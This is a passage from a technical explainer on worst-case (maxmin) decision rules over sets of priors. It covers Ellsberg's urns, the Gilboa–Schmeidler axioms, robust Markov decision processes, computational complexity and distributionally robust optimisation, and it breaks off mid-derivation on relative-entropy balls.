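# Worst-Case Decisions over Sets of Priors in AI and Control, and What They Cost to Compute

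## Planning with a model that may be wrong

Robust decision-making is the study of how to choose well when the model behind a choice may be wrong. A planner normally estimates how likely each outcome is, treats the estimate as the truth, and computes the best action. One alternative is to keep a set of probability distributions and choose the action whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Versions of this rule exist in statistics, economics, control engineering, operations research and machine learning. Applying the rule can take a computer anywhere from a moment to an impractically long time, depending on the shape of the set.

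### An error that reverses the decision

A person must choose between two actions. Action A has a utility of 10 with probability p and −100 otherwise, while action B has a utility of 1 for certain. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. An action's expected utility is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability, so A's is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100.

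Suppose the planner has watched A succeed in 19 out of 20 trials and estimates p at 0.95. Then A is worth 4.5 and easily beats B. At p = 0.85, A is worth −6.5. The two actions tie at p = 101/110, about 0.918, so A is the wrong choice if the estimate is too high by little more than three percentage points. The trials don't rule out p = 0.85, which would still produce at least 19 successes in 20 trials about 18 per cent of the time.

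A prior is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, or over whole histories of events, that the decision maker holds before deciding. In this example, the number p determines the prior. Someone torn between 0.95 and 0.85 could take the Bayesian approach of giving each value a weight and averaging them, which produces a single prior again. A is then better if 0.95 gets more than about 68 per cent of the weight, and B is better if it gets less. Someone with no grounds for any particular weights could instead keep both priors, compare the worst cases, −6.5 for A against 1 for B, and choose B. Keeping a set of priors does not always favour the safe action. If p lies somewhere between 0.93 and 0.97, A is worth at least 2.3, which is more than the 1 from B.

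*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) examines how much a wrong model matters in a standard problem from economics, in which the manager of a bus depot decides each month whether to maintain an engine or replace it. Maintenance costs rise with mileage, so the best plan depends on how far the buses are likely to travel. Blesch and Eisenhauer estimated those probabilities from 4,292 monthly observations of 37 buses and computed the optimal plan for the estimate. They then simulated that plan under the least favourable probabilities inside a 95 per cent confidence region, sized as if there were 55 observations for each mileage level. The chance of a month that added 10,000 miles or more rose only from about 1.2 to 2.5 per cent, but the plan did about 14 per cent worse than its model had predicted. That figure is for a deliberately bad case, and Blesch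 and Eisenhauer had also raised the maintenance and replacement costs above their empirical estimates, because with the original costs the mileage probabilities hardly affected the decisions.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) divides uncertainty into three kinds, following *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016). Risk is uncertainty about the outcome when the probability distribution is known, as in roulette. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which distribution in a set is correct, assuming one of them is. Misspecification means that the true process differs from the model in use, and possibly from every model under consideration. Formenti uses the word only when every model under consideration is wrong, while Blesch and Eisenhauer also apply it to a single estimate that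 misses the true value.

*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) gives a medical example of ambiguity. It compares the results from five online calculators of heart-disease risk, which were given the same readings in May 2010 for a 70-year-old couple, both smokers. The man's estimated chance of developing the disease within ten years ranged from 25 to 53 per cent, and the woman's from 11 to 27. A patient who uses one calculator faces risk, because it gives a single probability, but a patient who consults all five faces ambiguity, because their probabilities differ. If all five rely on data from people unlike this couple, the correct probability may lie outside the range.

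A model can be wrong in ways that call for different remedies. The simplest error is a wrong parameter. For example, action A succeeds with a constant probability p of 0.85, but the planner believes p is 0.95. More trials will correct this error. A second error is a wrong model class, where no parameter value describes the process, so more data will not help. Suppose A pays 10 with probability 0.95, loses 100 with probability 0.04 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is 9.5 − 4 − 10 = −4.5, but a planner whose model allows only two outcomes can estimate p perfectly and still choose badly. A third possibility is that the world changes. If p fell after the trials, the older data make the estimate too high, even if it was exactly right when they were collected.

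Statisticians call the distribution of outcomes for given parameter values a likelihood, and often keep "prior" for the distribution over the parameters. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, use these terms to separate two kinds of doubt. A decision maker may accept a family of likelihoods but be unsure what prior to put over it, or may have a single prior but distrust the likelihood. Averaging a likelihood over its parameters gives a distribution over outcomes, which is a prior in the broader sense defined above, so either doubt can produce a set of priors.

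The border between ambiguity and misspecification depends partly on what the planner includes in the set. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing (2021)* notes that the distinction may look artificial, and ties ambiguity to a restricted, often parametric, family of models. If the planner enlarges that family enough, what was misspecification becomes ambiguity. But a set that contains every distribution doesn't help the planner choose. If p may be anything from 0 to 1, the worst case for A is a certain loss of 100, whatever the trials showed. Hansen and Marinacci point out more generally that a planner who allows for too many kinds of misspecification may be able to say little of value about the decision. Much of the difficulty is in choosing a set large enough to include the plausible errors but small enough to leave a useful choice.

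### Decisions in sequence

Most planning involves a chain of choices, each of which affects the options available later. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) builds an MDP from a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities. The probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s is often written P(s′ | s, a). Each move earns a reward r(s, a, s′). A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ<sup>t</sup>, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

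A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can use everything that has happened so far and can randomise, while a stationary policy uses only the current state. A policy's value function gives the expected total discounted reward starting from each state.

To find the best policy, a planner could in principle compare all of them. The Bellman equation avoids this by relating the best achievable value in each state to the values of the states that might come next:

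$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

For each action, the planner adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state and averages over the possible next states. It then keeps the largest of these averages. With finitely many states and actions, the equation has exactly one solution. Choosing a maximising action in each state gives a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

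Value iteration solves the equation by starting with any guess at the values, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the new guess. A small example from Grand-Clément has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one, while action 2 reverses the two probabilities. The good and bad states both lead back to the start. Leaving the good state earns a reward of 1, and no other move earns anything. With p = 0.95, γ = 0.9 and an initial guess of zero everywhere, the successive values of the start state are 0, 0.855, 0.855 and 1.548, and they rise towards 4.5. The best policy always takes action 1. If p is actually 0.4, that policy is worth only about 1.89, while always taking action 2 would be worth about 2.84.

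Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the initial error to a hundredth therefore takes at most 44 sweeps when γ is 0.9, 459 when it is 0.99, and about 46,000 when it is 0.9999, the discount factor in the bus problem. One sweep takes a number of arithmetic operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The planner can stop early, because if the values are within ε of the true ones, the policy that acts on them loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). This bound covers only errors in the computation, not errors in the transition probabilities. Those affect the value in a more complicated way, because the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied together.

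### From transition probabilities to priors over histories

Once the planner fixes a policy π and the transition probabilities, the chance of any finite history follows by multiplication. Write p₀ for the distribution of the first state and h<sub>t</sub> for the history up to time t. Then

$$\Pr(s_0,a_0,s_1,\ldots,s_T)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends this to infinite histories. So for a given policy, each candidate for P determines one prior over histories, and a set of candidates determines a set of priors. In the three-state example, under the policy that always takes action 1, the probability that the first two moves out of the start state both reach the good state is p², which is 0.9025 if p is 0.95 and 0.36 if p is 0.6. The comparison between A and B carries over to planning, with policies in place of actions and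 histories in place of outcomes. A robust MDP is an MDP whose transition probabilities lie in a set and whose policies are judged by their worst case over that set.

The same interval can describe different sets of priors. Suppose a move out of the start state reaches the good state with probability p, which lies between 0.6 and 0.95, and otherwise reaches the bad state. Consider the chance that the first such move reaches the good state and the second reaches the bad one. If p is unknown but constant, that chance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.24. If p may change at every visit to the start state, it can be 0.95 the first time and 0.6 the second, which raises the chance to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. A planner who gives an interval for every transition probability must therefore also specify whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed and whether they can vary independently of one another. These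 choices affect how cautious the best policy is and how hard it is to compute.

### What "hard to compute" means

Computer scientists classify methods by how their running time grows with the length of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. Exponential running time grows far faster. For an input of length 100, the cube is a million steps, while 2<sup>100</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

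Input length includes the digits of the numbers, so a polynomial-time method may slow down when the same problem arrives with more decimal places. A strongly polynomial method avoids this: the count of arithmetic operations depends only on how many numbers there are, for instance on the numbers of states and actions, and not on how many digits each has. (The definition also requires that the intermediate numbers not grow out of hand.)

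In ordinary discounted MDPs, value iteration can take much longer to find an exactly optimal policy than a nearly optimal one. A planner can write such an MDP as a linear programme, with a linear objective and linear constraints, and solve it in polynomial time. Value iteration also runs in time polynomial in the input's bit length when the discount factor is fixed. But Feinberg and Huang (2013), in *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming*, showed that the time it needs to reach an exactly optimal policy can grow exponentially with the number of actions. By contrast, *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (2020) proves that the same method finds a policy within any chosen tolerance of the optimum in strongly polynomial time.

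Policy iteration, the main alternative, evaluates the current policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. Yinyu Ye proved in 2011 that it is strongly polynomial for a fixed discount factor. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes (2026)* gives examples on which Howard's original version takes exponentially many rounds when the discount factor can approach 1, even though every transition is deterministic. A different rule for switching actions, named after George Dantzig, solves those deterministic problems in strongly polynomial time for any discount factor, so the slowness of one algorithm is only weak evidence that a problem is hard.

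NP-hardness is a property of the problem itself. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every question in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect none exists.

An NP-hardness result means only that no efficient method is likely to solve every input in a family. For example, deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard. But if the list has 50 numbers no larger than 100, a computer can solve it quickly by filling in a table of reachable sums with at most about 125,000 entries. The hard lists are those with very large numbers. Similarly, a robust planning problem may be NP-hard for arbitrary sets of priors but easy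 for the sets that a particular application needs. Even when an exact solution is hard to compute, an efficient method may still find a good approximation.

### Where the idea came from

Abraham Wald made worst-case performance a general criterion in statistics, in work that culminated in a 1950 book. He treated a statistical procedure as a function from data to decisions, evaluated it under every possible value of the unknown parameters, and proposed choosing the procedure whose worst result was best. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) points out that work in this tradition often assumes the correct model is among those considered. In 1951, Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking the minimum over a set of priors, as a middle way between Wald's criterion and a single Bayesian prior.

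Economists came to the question through Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where the probabilities are known or calculable, from uncertainty, where they are not. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain appealing axioms acts as if they held a single prior. Daniel Ellsberg challenged those axioms in 1961 with two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 black and 50 white, the other with black and white in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single prior fits that preference, because black and white in the second urn would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one. Itzhak Gilboa and Massimo Marinacci add an objection that does not depend on how people behave. Savage's axioms require a decision maker to have a prior but do not determine which one, and it is hard to call a weighty decision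 rational if it rests on an arbitrary prior. In 1989 Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the rule that ranks options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors.

Control engineers had a more practical motive, since a controller designed from an approximate model of a machine has to work on the machine itself. From the 1970s, they developed methods that treat the design problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the modelling error. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought these methods into economics. Their chapter *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (2014) relates several such games to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

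MDPs grew out of operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, when a typical problem was how much stock to order and when. Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games of 1953 already had a second player who could work against the first. Most current work on robust MDPs descends from papers published in 2005 by Garud Iyengar and, separately, by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its policy by trial and error, has since given the subject new problems. Such a system usually knows the transition probabilities only from a finite sample or from an imperfect simulator of the real environment.

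## The worst-case expected utility rule

Suppose the result of an option f depends on a state s that the planner does not know, and write u(f(s)) for the utility of that result. Under a prior P, the option has an expected utility E<sub>P</sub>[u(f)]. Maxmin expected utility takes a set of priors C and gives each option the value

$$V(f)=\min_{P\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)].$$

The planner chooses the option whose minimum expected utility over the set of priors is highest. The inner problem is to compute that minimum for a fixed option, and any prior that attains it is a worst-case prior for that option.

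In the earlier choice, action A has an expected utility of 110p − 100, and action B is worth 1 for certain. If p lies between 0.85 and 0.99, A's expected utility ranges from −6.5 to 8.9. A's value under the rule is the minimum, −6.5, so the planner picks B. The upper end of the interval for p does not affect A's value, so the planner would still pick B if that end were 1 instead of 0.99.

Different options can have different worst-case priors. A bet that pays only when A fails is worth least at p = 0.99, so a planner who follows the rule is not acting on a single pessimistic estimate of p. Adding every mixture of the priors in C to the set does not change any option's worst-case value, because the expected utility under a mixture is an average of the expected utilities under its components and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Theorists therefore usually assume that C is convex.

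### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Besides his pair of urns, Ellsberg described a single urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single prior fits both choices. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, the expected utility of a bet is the probability of winning it. Preferring red to black requires P(red) > P(black). Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), which simplifies to P(black) > P(red).

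The set of priors now contains one prior for each possible composition of the urn. In each prior, red has probability 1/3, black has probability b, and yellow has probability 2/3 − b, where b can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning | Lowest chance over the set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

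The rule ranks red above black and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow", as people do. The worst-case prior is b = 0 for the bet on black and b = 2/3 for the bet on "red or yellow". Any interval for b with 1/3 strictly inside it gives the same two rankings, so the planner need not be wholly ignorant of the urn. With b between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, black is worth 0.3 and "red or yellow" is worth 0.6.

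Ellsberg's urns prompted many experiments (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013). Most subjects choose as Ellsberg expected when the prizes are gains, but some experiments find that people prefer the ambiguous bet when they stand to lose. The maxmin rule cannot explain that preference.

### What the axioms do

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences are equivalent to following the rule. In their framework, an option gives a lottery with known odds in each state. Two options f and g can therefore be mixed. The mixture αf + (1 − α)g gives, in every state, f's result with probability α and g's result otherwise.

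Four of their six axioms are routine. The person can rank any two options, and the rankings are transitive. If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse. An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. The person strictly prefers at least one option to another.

Ordinary expected utility theory would add the independence axiom, by which mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking. The urn gives a reason to doubt this. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 under the rule. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets to hold, the chance of winning is ½b + ½(2/3 − b), which is 1/3 whatever the urn contains. Independence would make the coin toss worth no more than either bet, but it has removed the ambiguity. Gilboa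 and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker conditions:

- **Certainty independence.** If h gives the same result in every state, then f is better than g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h is better than αg + (1 − α)h, for every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If f and g are equally good, then any mixture of them is at least as good as f.

By their theorem, preferences satisfy these two axioms, together with ranking, continuity and monotonicity, if and only if some utility function u and closed convex set C represent those preferences through the maxmin formula. C is unique if the person strictly prefers at least one option to another.

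To see how the axioms produce a minimum, let I(a) be the value of a list a of utilities, one for each state. Certainty independence means that rescaling the list or adding a constant to every entry does the same to its value: I(λa + k) = λI(a) + k for any positive λ. Uncertainty aversion makes I concave, so a mixture is worth at least the average of its parts. A concave function is the lowest of all the flat planes that touch its graph from above, and because I scales with a, each of these planes is a weighted sum of the utilities. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and they sum to one because adding k to every utility adds exactly k to the value. Each plane is therefore an expectation under some prior, and I is the lowest of these expectations.

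If independence held in full, a single plane would be enough. According to Gilboa and Marinacci, C contains just one prior if and only if an even mixture of two equally good options is never better than either.

The theorem derives the set from preferences, whereas engineers and statisticians build a set from data or physical tolerances and then use it to make a choice. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) connect the two traditions in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) typically minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions chosen using a sample. They point out that the size of the set in the economists' theorem reflects both how little the decision maker knows and how cautious the decision maker is. Because the axioms don't separate the two, an engineer can't use them to decide how large a set to build around a given sample.

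### A game against Nature

Theorists often describe the rule as a game. The planner chooses an option f, and an opponent called Nature chooses a prior P from C to make the planner's expected utility U(f, P) as low as possible. If Nature had to choose first, the planner could respond to the prior and would do at least as well:

$$\max_f\min_{P\in C}U(f,P)\;\le\;\min_{P\in C}\max_f U(f,P).$$

The two sides can differ. Suppose the planner must bet on either black or yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Each bet has a lowest value of 0, so the left side is 0. On the right, Nature does best by setting b = 1/3, which limits the planner to 1/3. Randomising makes the two sides equal, because choosing between the bets with a fair coin gives the planner an expected value of 1/3 whatever b is.

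Randomising helps here because the two bets have different worst-case priors and Nature cannot make b depend on the coin toss. If Nature could choose b after the toss, each bet would again be worth 0. Randomising does not help in the choice between A and B, because playing A with probability q is worth 1 − 7.5q at p = 0.85, which is highest when q is zero.

A pair (f\*, P\*) is a saddle point if neither side can gain by changing its choice alone:

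$$U(f,P^*)\;\le\;U(f^*,P^*)\;\le\;U(f^*,P)\quad\text{for every option } f \text{ and every } P\in C.$$

At a saddle point, the two sides of the earlier inequality are equal. P\* is then a least favourable prior, and the robust choice f\* also maximizes expected utility under P\* alone.

A minimax theorem gives conditions for the swap. With finitely many states and basic options, it is enough that C is closed and convex and that the planner can randomise freely. For richer problems, Hansen and Sargent cite a 1952 theorem by Ky Fan, which applies when the planner's decision rules form a convex set and expected utility satisfies a generalised form of concavity in the rule. The theorem also requires continuity and compactness conditions. Convexity of C matters for the swap even though it never affects an option's value. If the urn's sixty other balls were either all black or all yellow, and C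 contained only those two priors, the planner would get 2/3 when Nature moved first, because the planner would know which colour to bet on. The least favourable prior, b = 1/3, is an even mixture of the two, and it need not be a prior that anyone proposed as a description of the urn.

If a saddle point exists and the best response to P\* is unique, that response is the robust choice, so a planner can find it by computing P\* and then solving an ordinary problem. When the best response is not unique, this method can pick a choice that is not robust. At b = 1/3, for example, betting on black, betting on yellow and tossing the coin are all worth 1/3, but only the coin toss keeps that value when b changes.

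Hansen and Sargent give an example in which a planner sees some data and must decide which of two statistical models produced them. They start from a baseline prior but let Nature choose any prior over the two models. The robust procedure sets its threshold for choosing model 1 so that the expected utility is the same whichever model is true. When both correct answers are worth 1, the least favourable prior gives each model a probability of 0.5. When correctly identifying model 2 is worth only 0.5, that prior gives model 2 a probability of 0.78. A Bayesian would tend to neglect model 2 when identifying it is worth so little, so Nature lowers expected utility by making model 2 more likely. The least favourable prior therefore depends on the stakes and the available decisions, not just on the evidence. Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting it for plausibility but do not treat it as the planner's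 belief.

### Close relatives

Wald's maximin rule is the case where C contains every distribution over the states. The worst-case distribution then puts all the probability on the worst state, so the value of an option is its lowest utility, min<sub>s</sub> u(f(s)), which is −100 for action A. In Wald's statistical problems, the state is an unknown parameter and u(f(s)) is already an average over the data that parameter would generate, so his rule does not necessarily assume the worst possible sample.

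Statisticians call maxmin expected utility Gamma-minimax when the priors concern an unknown parameter. They write Γ for the set of priors, use loss to mean negative utility, and choose the procedure whose largest average loss over Γ is smallest. This is Wald's rule when Γ contains every prior and the Bayesian rule when it contains only one. Hurwicz called the same general rule the "generalized Bayes-minimax principle". Minimax regret, which Savage suggested, is a different rule because it compares each option with the best one available in the same state.

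All these rules divide priors sharply into those that count and those that do not. Variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini axiomatised in 2006, let Nature choose any prior but attach a penalty c(P) to it:

$$V(f)=\min_{P}\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]+c(P)\bigr\}.$$

The penalty is convex, never negative, and zero at its lowest. Setting it to zero inside C and to infinity outside gives back the maxmin rule. Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences instead make it proportional to the relative entropy R(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) log[P(s)/Q(s)], which measures how far P lies from a nominal model Q. The minimum then has a closed form:

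$$\min_P\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]+\lambda R(P\,\|\,Q)\bigr\}=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\bigr].$$

The minimising prior multiplies each Q(s) by e<sup>−u(f(s))/λ</sup> and rescales the results to sum to one, which shifts probability towards states with low utility. A large λ keeps this prior close to Q. With a nominal p of 0.95, action A has an expected utility of 4.5. When λ = 200, p falls to about 0.916 and A is worth 2.8 after the penalty, still more than B. When λ = 100, p falls to about 0.863 and A is worth only 0.45, so the planner switches to B.

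Multiplier preferences do not satisfy certainty independence. If λ stays at 100 and the stakes are halved, so that A yields 5 or −50 and B yields 0.5, then A is worth 1.4 and ranks above B, although B ranked higher at full stakes. Under the maxmin rule, halving every utility halves every value, so the ranking cannot change. Gilboa and Marinacci defend the weaker axiom behind variational preferences by arguing that people may reasonably rank two options differently when the stakes are so small that both are nearly constant.

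### Doubting the prior and doubting the likelihood

Penalties also allow a planner to treat doubt about a prior over parameters separately from doubt about the likelihood. Hansen and Sargent start with a baseline prior π over parameters θ and a baseline likelihood ℓ(x | θ), and let Nature replace both, at separate prices. With relative entropy as the measure of distance, the value of an option is

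$$\min_{\pi',\,\ell'}\;\sum_\theta \pi'(\theta)\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{\ell'(\cdot\mid\theta)}[u(f)]+\xi_2R\bigl(\ell'(\cdot\mid\theta)\,\|\,\ell(\cdot\mid\theta)\bigr)\Bigr]+\xi_1R(\pi'\,\|\,\pi).$$

A low ξ₁ means strong doubt about the prior, and a low ξ₂ means strong doubt about the likelihood. Suppose the planner considers two parameter values for action A, p = 0.95 and p = 0.85. If only the prior is in doubt, the worst Nature can do is put all the weight on 0.85, so A is worth at least −6.5. If the likelihood is also in doubt, with ξ₂ = 100, Nature can also distort the model p = 0.85, and A's value under that model drops to about −16.3. When ξ₁ and ξ₂ are equal, the two penalties combine into one on the joint distribution of parameters and outcomes. This is convenient to compute, but Hansen and Sargent find it too restrictive for many problems.

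Relative entropy does not protect against every misspecification, because it is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an event that Q rules out. If the nominal model allows A only two outcomes, 10 and −100, Nature cannot introduce a loss of 1,000, however low the penalty.

### One prior can dictate the choice

Gilboa and Marinacci report a common complaint that the rule seems almost paranoid, because the planner looks only at the lowest in a whole range of expected utilities. In the case of A and B, adding p = 0.5 to the set for completeness lowers A's value from −6.5 to −45, even if nobody takes that prior seriously.

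They answer that the set in the economists' theorem reflects a person's taste as well as their information, so someone who knows only that the probability lies in a large set D may act on a smaller set C inside it. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it is less useful to someone who builds the set from data. An engineer who applies the rule to a 99 per cent confidence region has chosen a degree of caution, whether or not anyone intended the 99 per cent that way.

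Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, rejects the charge that the worst-case rule is paranoid, because the planner does not believe the worst-case prior and remains undecided among all the members of C. He objects instead to the rule's choices, which put all the decision weight on one extreme assessment. He considers this the opposite of robust, since a robust choice ought to give every reasonable prior due weight.

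In 2008, Thibault Gajdos and colleagues proposed a compromise that shrinks the set of priors towards its centre. Nehring shows that the result depends on how the planner describes the states. Suppose a planner knows nothing about tomorrow's weather and distinguishes only rain from no rain. The central prior gives rain a probability of 1/2, and moving the whole set halfway towards it raises the lowest probability of rain from 0 to 1/4. If the planner splits "no rain" into cloud and sun, the central probability of rain falls to 1/3 and the lowest, after the same shrinkage, is 1/6. Offered a choice between a bet on rain and a known 0.2 chance of the same prize, the planner would take the bet under the first description and the known chance under the second, despite having no new information.

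Nehring also proves a result that favours the maxmin rule. Suppose a planner is completely ignorant, is averse to ambiguity, and never picks a dominated option. If the planner's choices are also consistent across menus of options and do not depend on how the states are labelled or divided, the only possible rule is a version of Wald's maximin with a tie-breaker. Nehring extends this result to general sets of priors. Anyone who finds maxmin too extreme must therefore give up one of these conditions, as Nehring does with consistency across menus, or deny that the set represents what the planner believes.

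### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that ambiguity aversion leads to choices most economists would call absurd, such as turning down free information. Ellsberg's 90-ball urn shows how this can happen. Before the draw, "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3. Suppose the planner can find out whether the ball is yellow before choosing between the two bets. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the planner updates each prior in the set by Bayes' rule, and the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which is at least 1/3. The probability of black can be as low as 0, so the planner now prefers "red or yellow".

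A planner who looks will therefore always end up with "red or yellow" or its equivalent, which was worth only 1/3 at the start. A planner who foresees this would refuse to look, and would even give up almost 1/3 of a unit of utility to avoid looking.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's own example concerns sunk costs and assumes that the planner can stick to a plan. With the same urn, the planner must bet on red or black, but can first pay a fee that turns a yellow ball from a loss into a win. The best plan is to bet on red if the planner has not paid and on black if the planner has. Once the planner learns that the ball is not yellow, any fee is already spent and the remaining bets are the same either way, but the plan still makes the choice depend on whether the planner paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that Ellsberg's subjects are making a mistake, because they apply a wariness that makes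 sense in everyday life, where the person offering a bet may have rigged the odds, to an urn that nobody can manipulate.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results follow from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In the urn example, looking harms the planner only because they will change course afterwards. A planner who could commit beforehand to "black or yellow" would lose nothing by looking, and refusing to look is a substitute for that commitment. Nehring adds that if aversion to ambiguity is rational, difficulty in planning over time may be a real feature of such situations rather than a sign that the theory is wrong. Neither reply removes the dependence on sunk costs that comes with keeping to the original plan.

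## Building a set of priors whose worst case can be computed

Engineers and statisticians usually build a set of priors by starting from a nominal model Q, often the observed frequencies in a sample, and adding every distribution within some distance r of it. The choice of distance determines which modelling errors the set covers and how hard the inner problem is to solve. These questions are central to distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering the field in 1958, in a study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

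Suppose there are n outcomes with nominal probabilities q<sub>s</sub>, and the option under study has utility u<sub>s</sub> in outcome s. The inner problem is to find the p in the set that minimises Σ<sub>s</sub> p<sub>s</sub>u<sub>s</sub>. Planners usually solve the dual problem instead, which is a maximisation over a few extra variables called multipliers. Every trial value of the multipliers gives a lower bound on the worst-case expected utility, and for the sets below, under mild conditions, the best of these bounds equals the worst case. Choosing the option with the best worst case means maximising a minimum, which standard solvers don't accept directly. Replacing the inner minimisation with its dual turns this into a single maximisation over options and multipliers together.

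### Probability intervals and L1 balls

The simplest set gives each outcome's probability a lower and an upper limit. To find the worst case, start every outcome at its lower limit and assign the remaining probability in order of increasing utility, filling each outcome to its upper limit before moving to the next. For example, suppose three outcomes have utilities 10, 4 and −20, and probability intervals of 0.2 to 0.4, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.3, respectively. The lower limits use up 0.7. Of the remaining 0.3, 0.2 goes to the worst outcome and 0.1 to the middle one, so the worst-case prior is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the expected utility is −2.

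An L1 ball limits the total change instead, by requiring Σ<sub>s</sub> |p<sub>s</sub> − q<sub>s</sub>| ≤ r. Half of this sum is the total variation distance, which equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn Q into P. Moving a unit of probability costs the planner the difference between its old and new utilities, so Nature should take probability from the best outcomes first and put all of it on the worst. With nominal probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and r = 0.8, Nature can move 0.4:

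| Step | Utility 10 | Utility 4 | Utility −20 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Empty the best outcome | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −8 |
| Move the remaining 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −10.4 |

Sorting the outcomes takes on the order of n log n steps, and the rest is one pass down the list. The dual has a single variable. If t = r/2 is the amount that can move and u<sub>min</sub> is the lowest utility, the worst-case value is

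$$t\,u_{\min}+\max_{\tau}\bigl\{(1-t)\,\tau-\mathbb{E}_Q[\max(\tau-u,0)]\bigr\}.$$

In the example, the best τ is 4 and the two terms are −8 and −2.4.

An L1 ball can put probability on outcomes that never appeared in the sample, so the worst case depends on which outcomes the planner lists as possible. Take action A from the earlier sections, which yields 10 with a nominal probability of 0.95 and −100 otherwise, and let Nature move 0.02 of the probability. If the planner lists only those two outcomes, A's worst-case value is 2.3, which still beats B. Adding a loss of 1,000 to the list, with a nominal probability of zero, lowers that value to −15.7. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most of the literature avoids this by admitting only distributions whose outcomes are all possible under Q, but such a set misses new kinds of loss, as a relative-entropy set does.

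### Relative entropy balls

A Kullback-Leibler ball contains every P whose relative entropy R(P‖Q) is at most r. With natural logarithms, the unit of r is the nat. To derive the dual, fix any λ > 0 and recall the tilted prior from multiplier preferences,

$$P_\lambda(s)=\frac{q_s\,e^{-u_s/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda},\qquad Z_\lambda=\sum_s q_s\,e^{-u_s/\lambda}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the utility gives u<sub>s</sub> = −λ log Z<sub>λ</sub> − λ log(P<sub>λ</sub>(s)/q<sub>s</sub>). Averaging both sides under an arbitrary P gives an exact identity:

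$$\mathbb{E}_P[u]=-\lambda\log Z_\lambda-\lambda R(P\,\|\,Q)+\lambda R(P\,\|\,P_\lambda).$$

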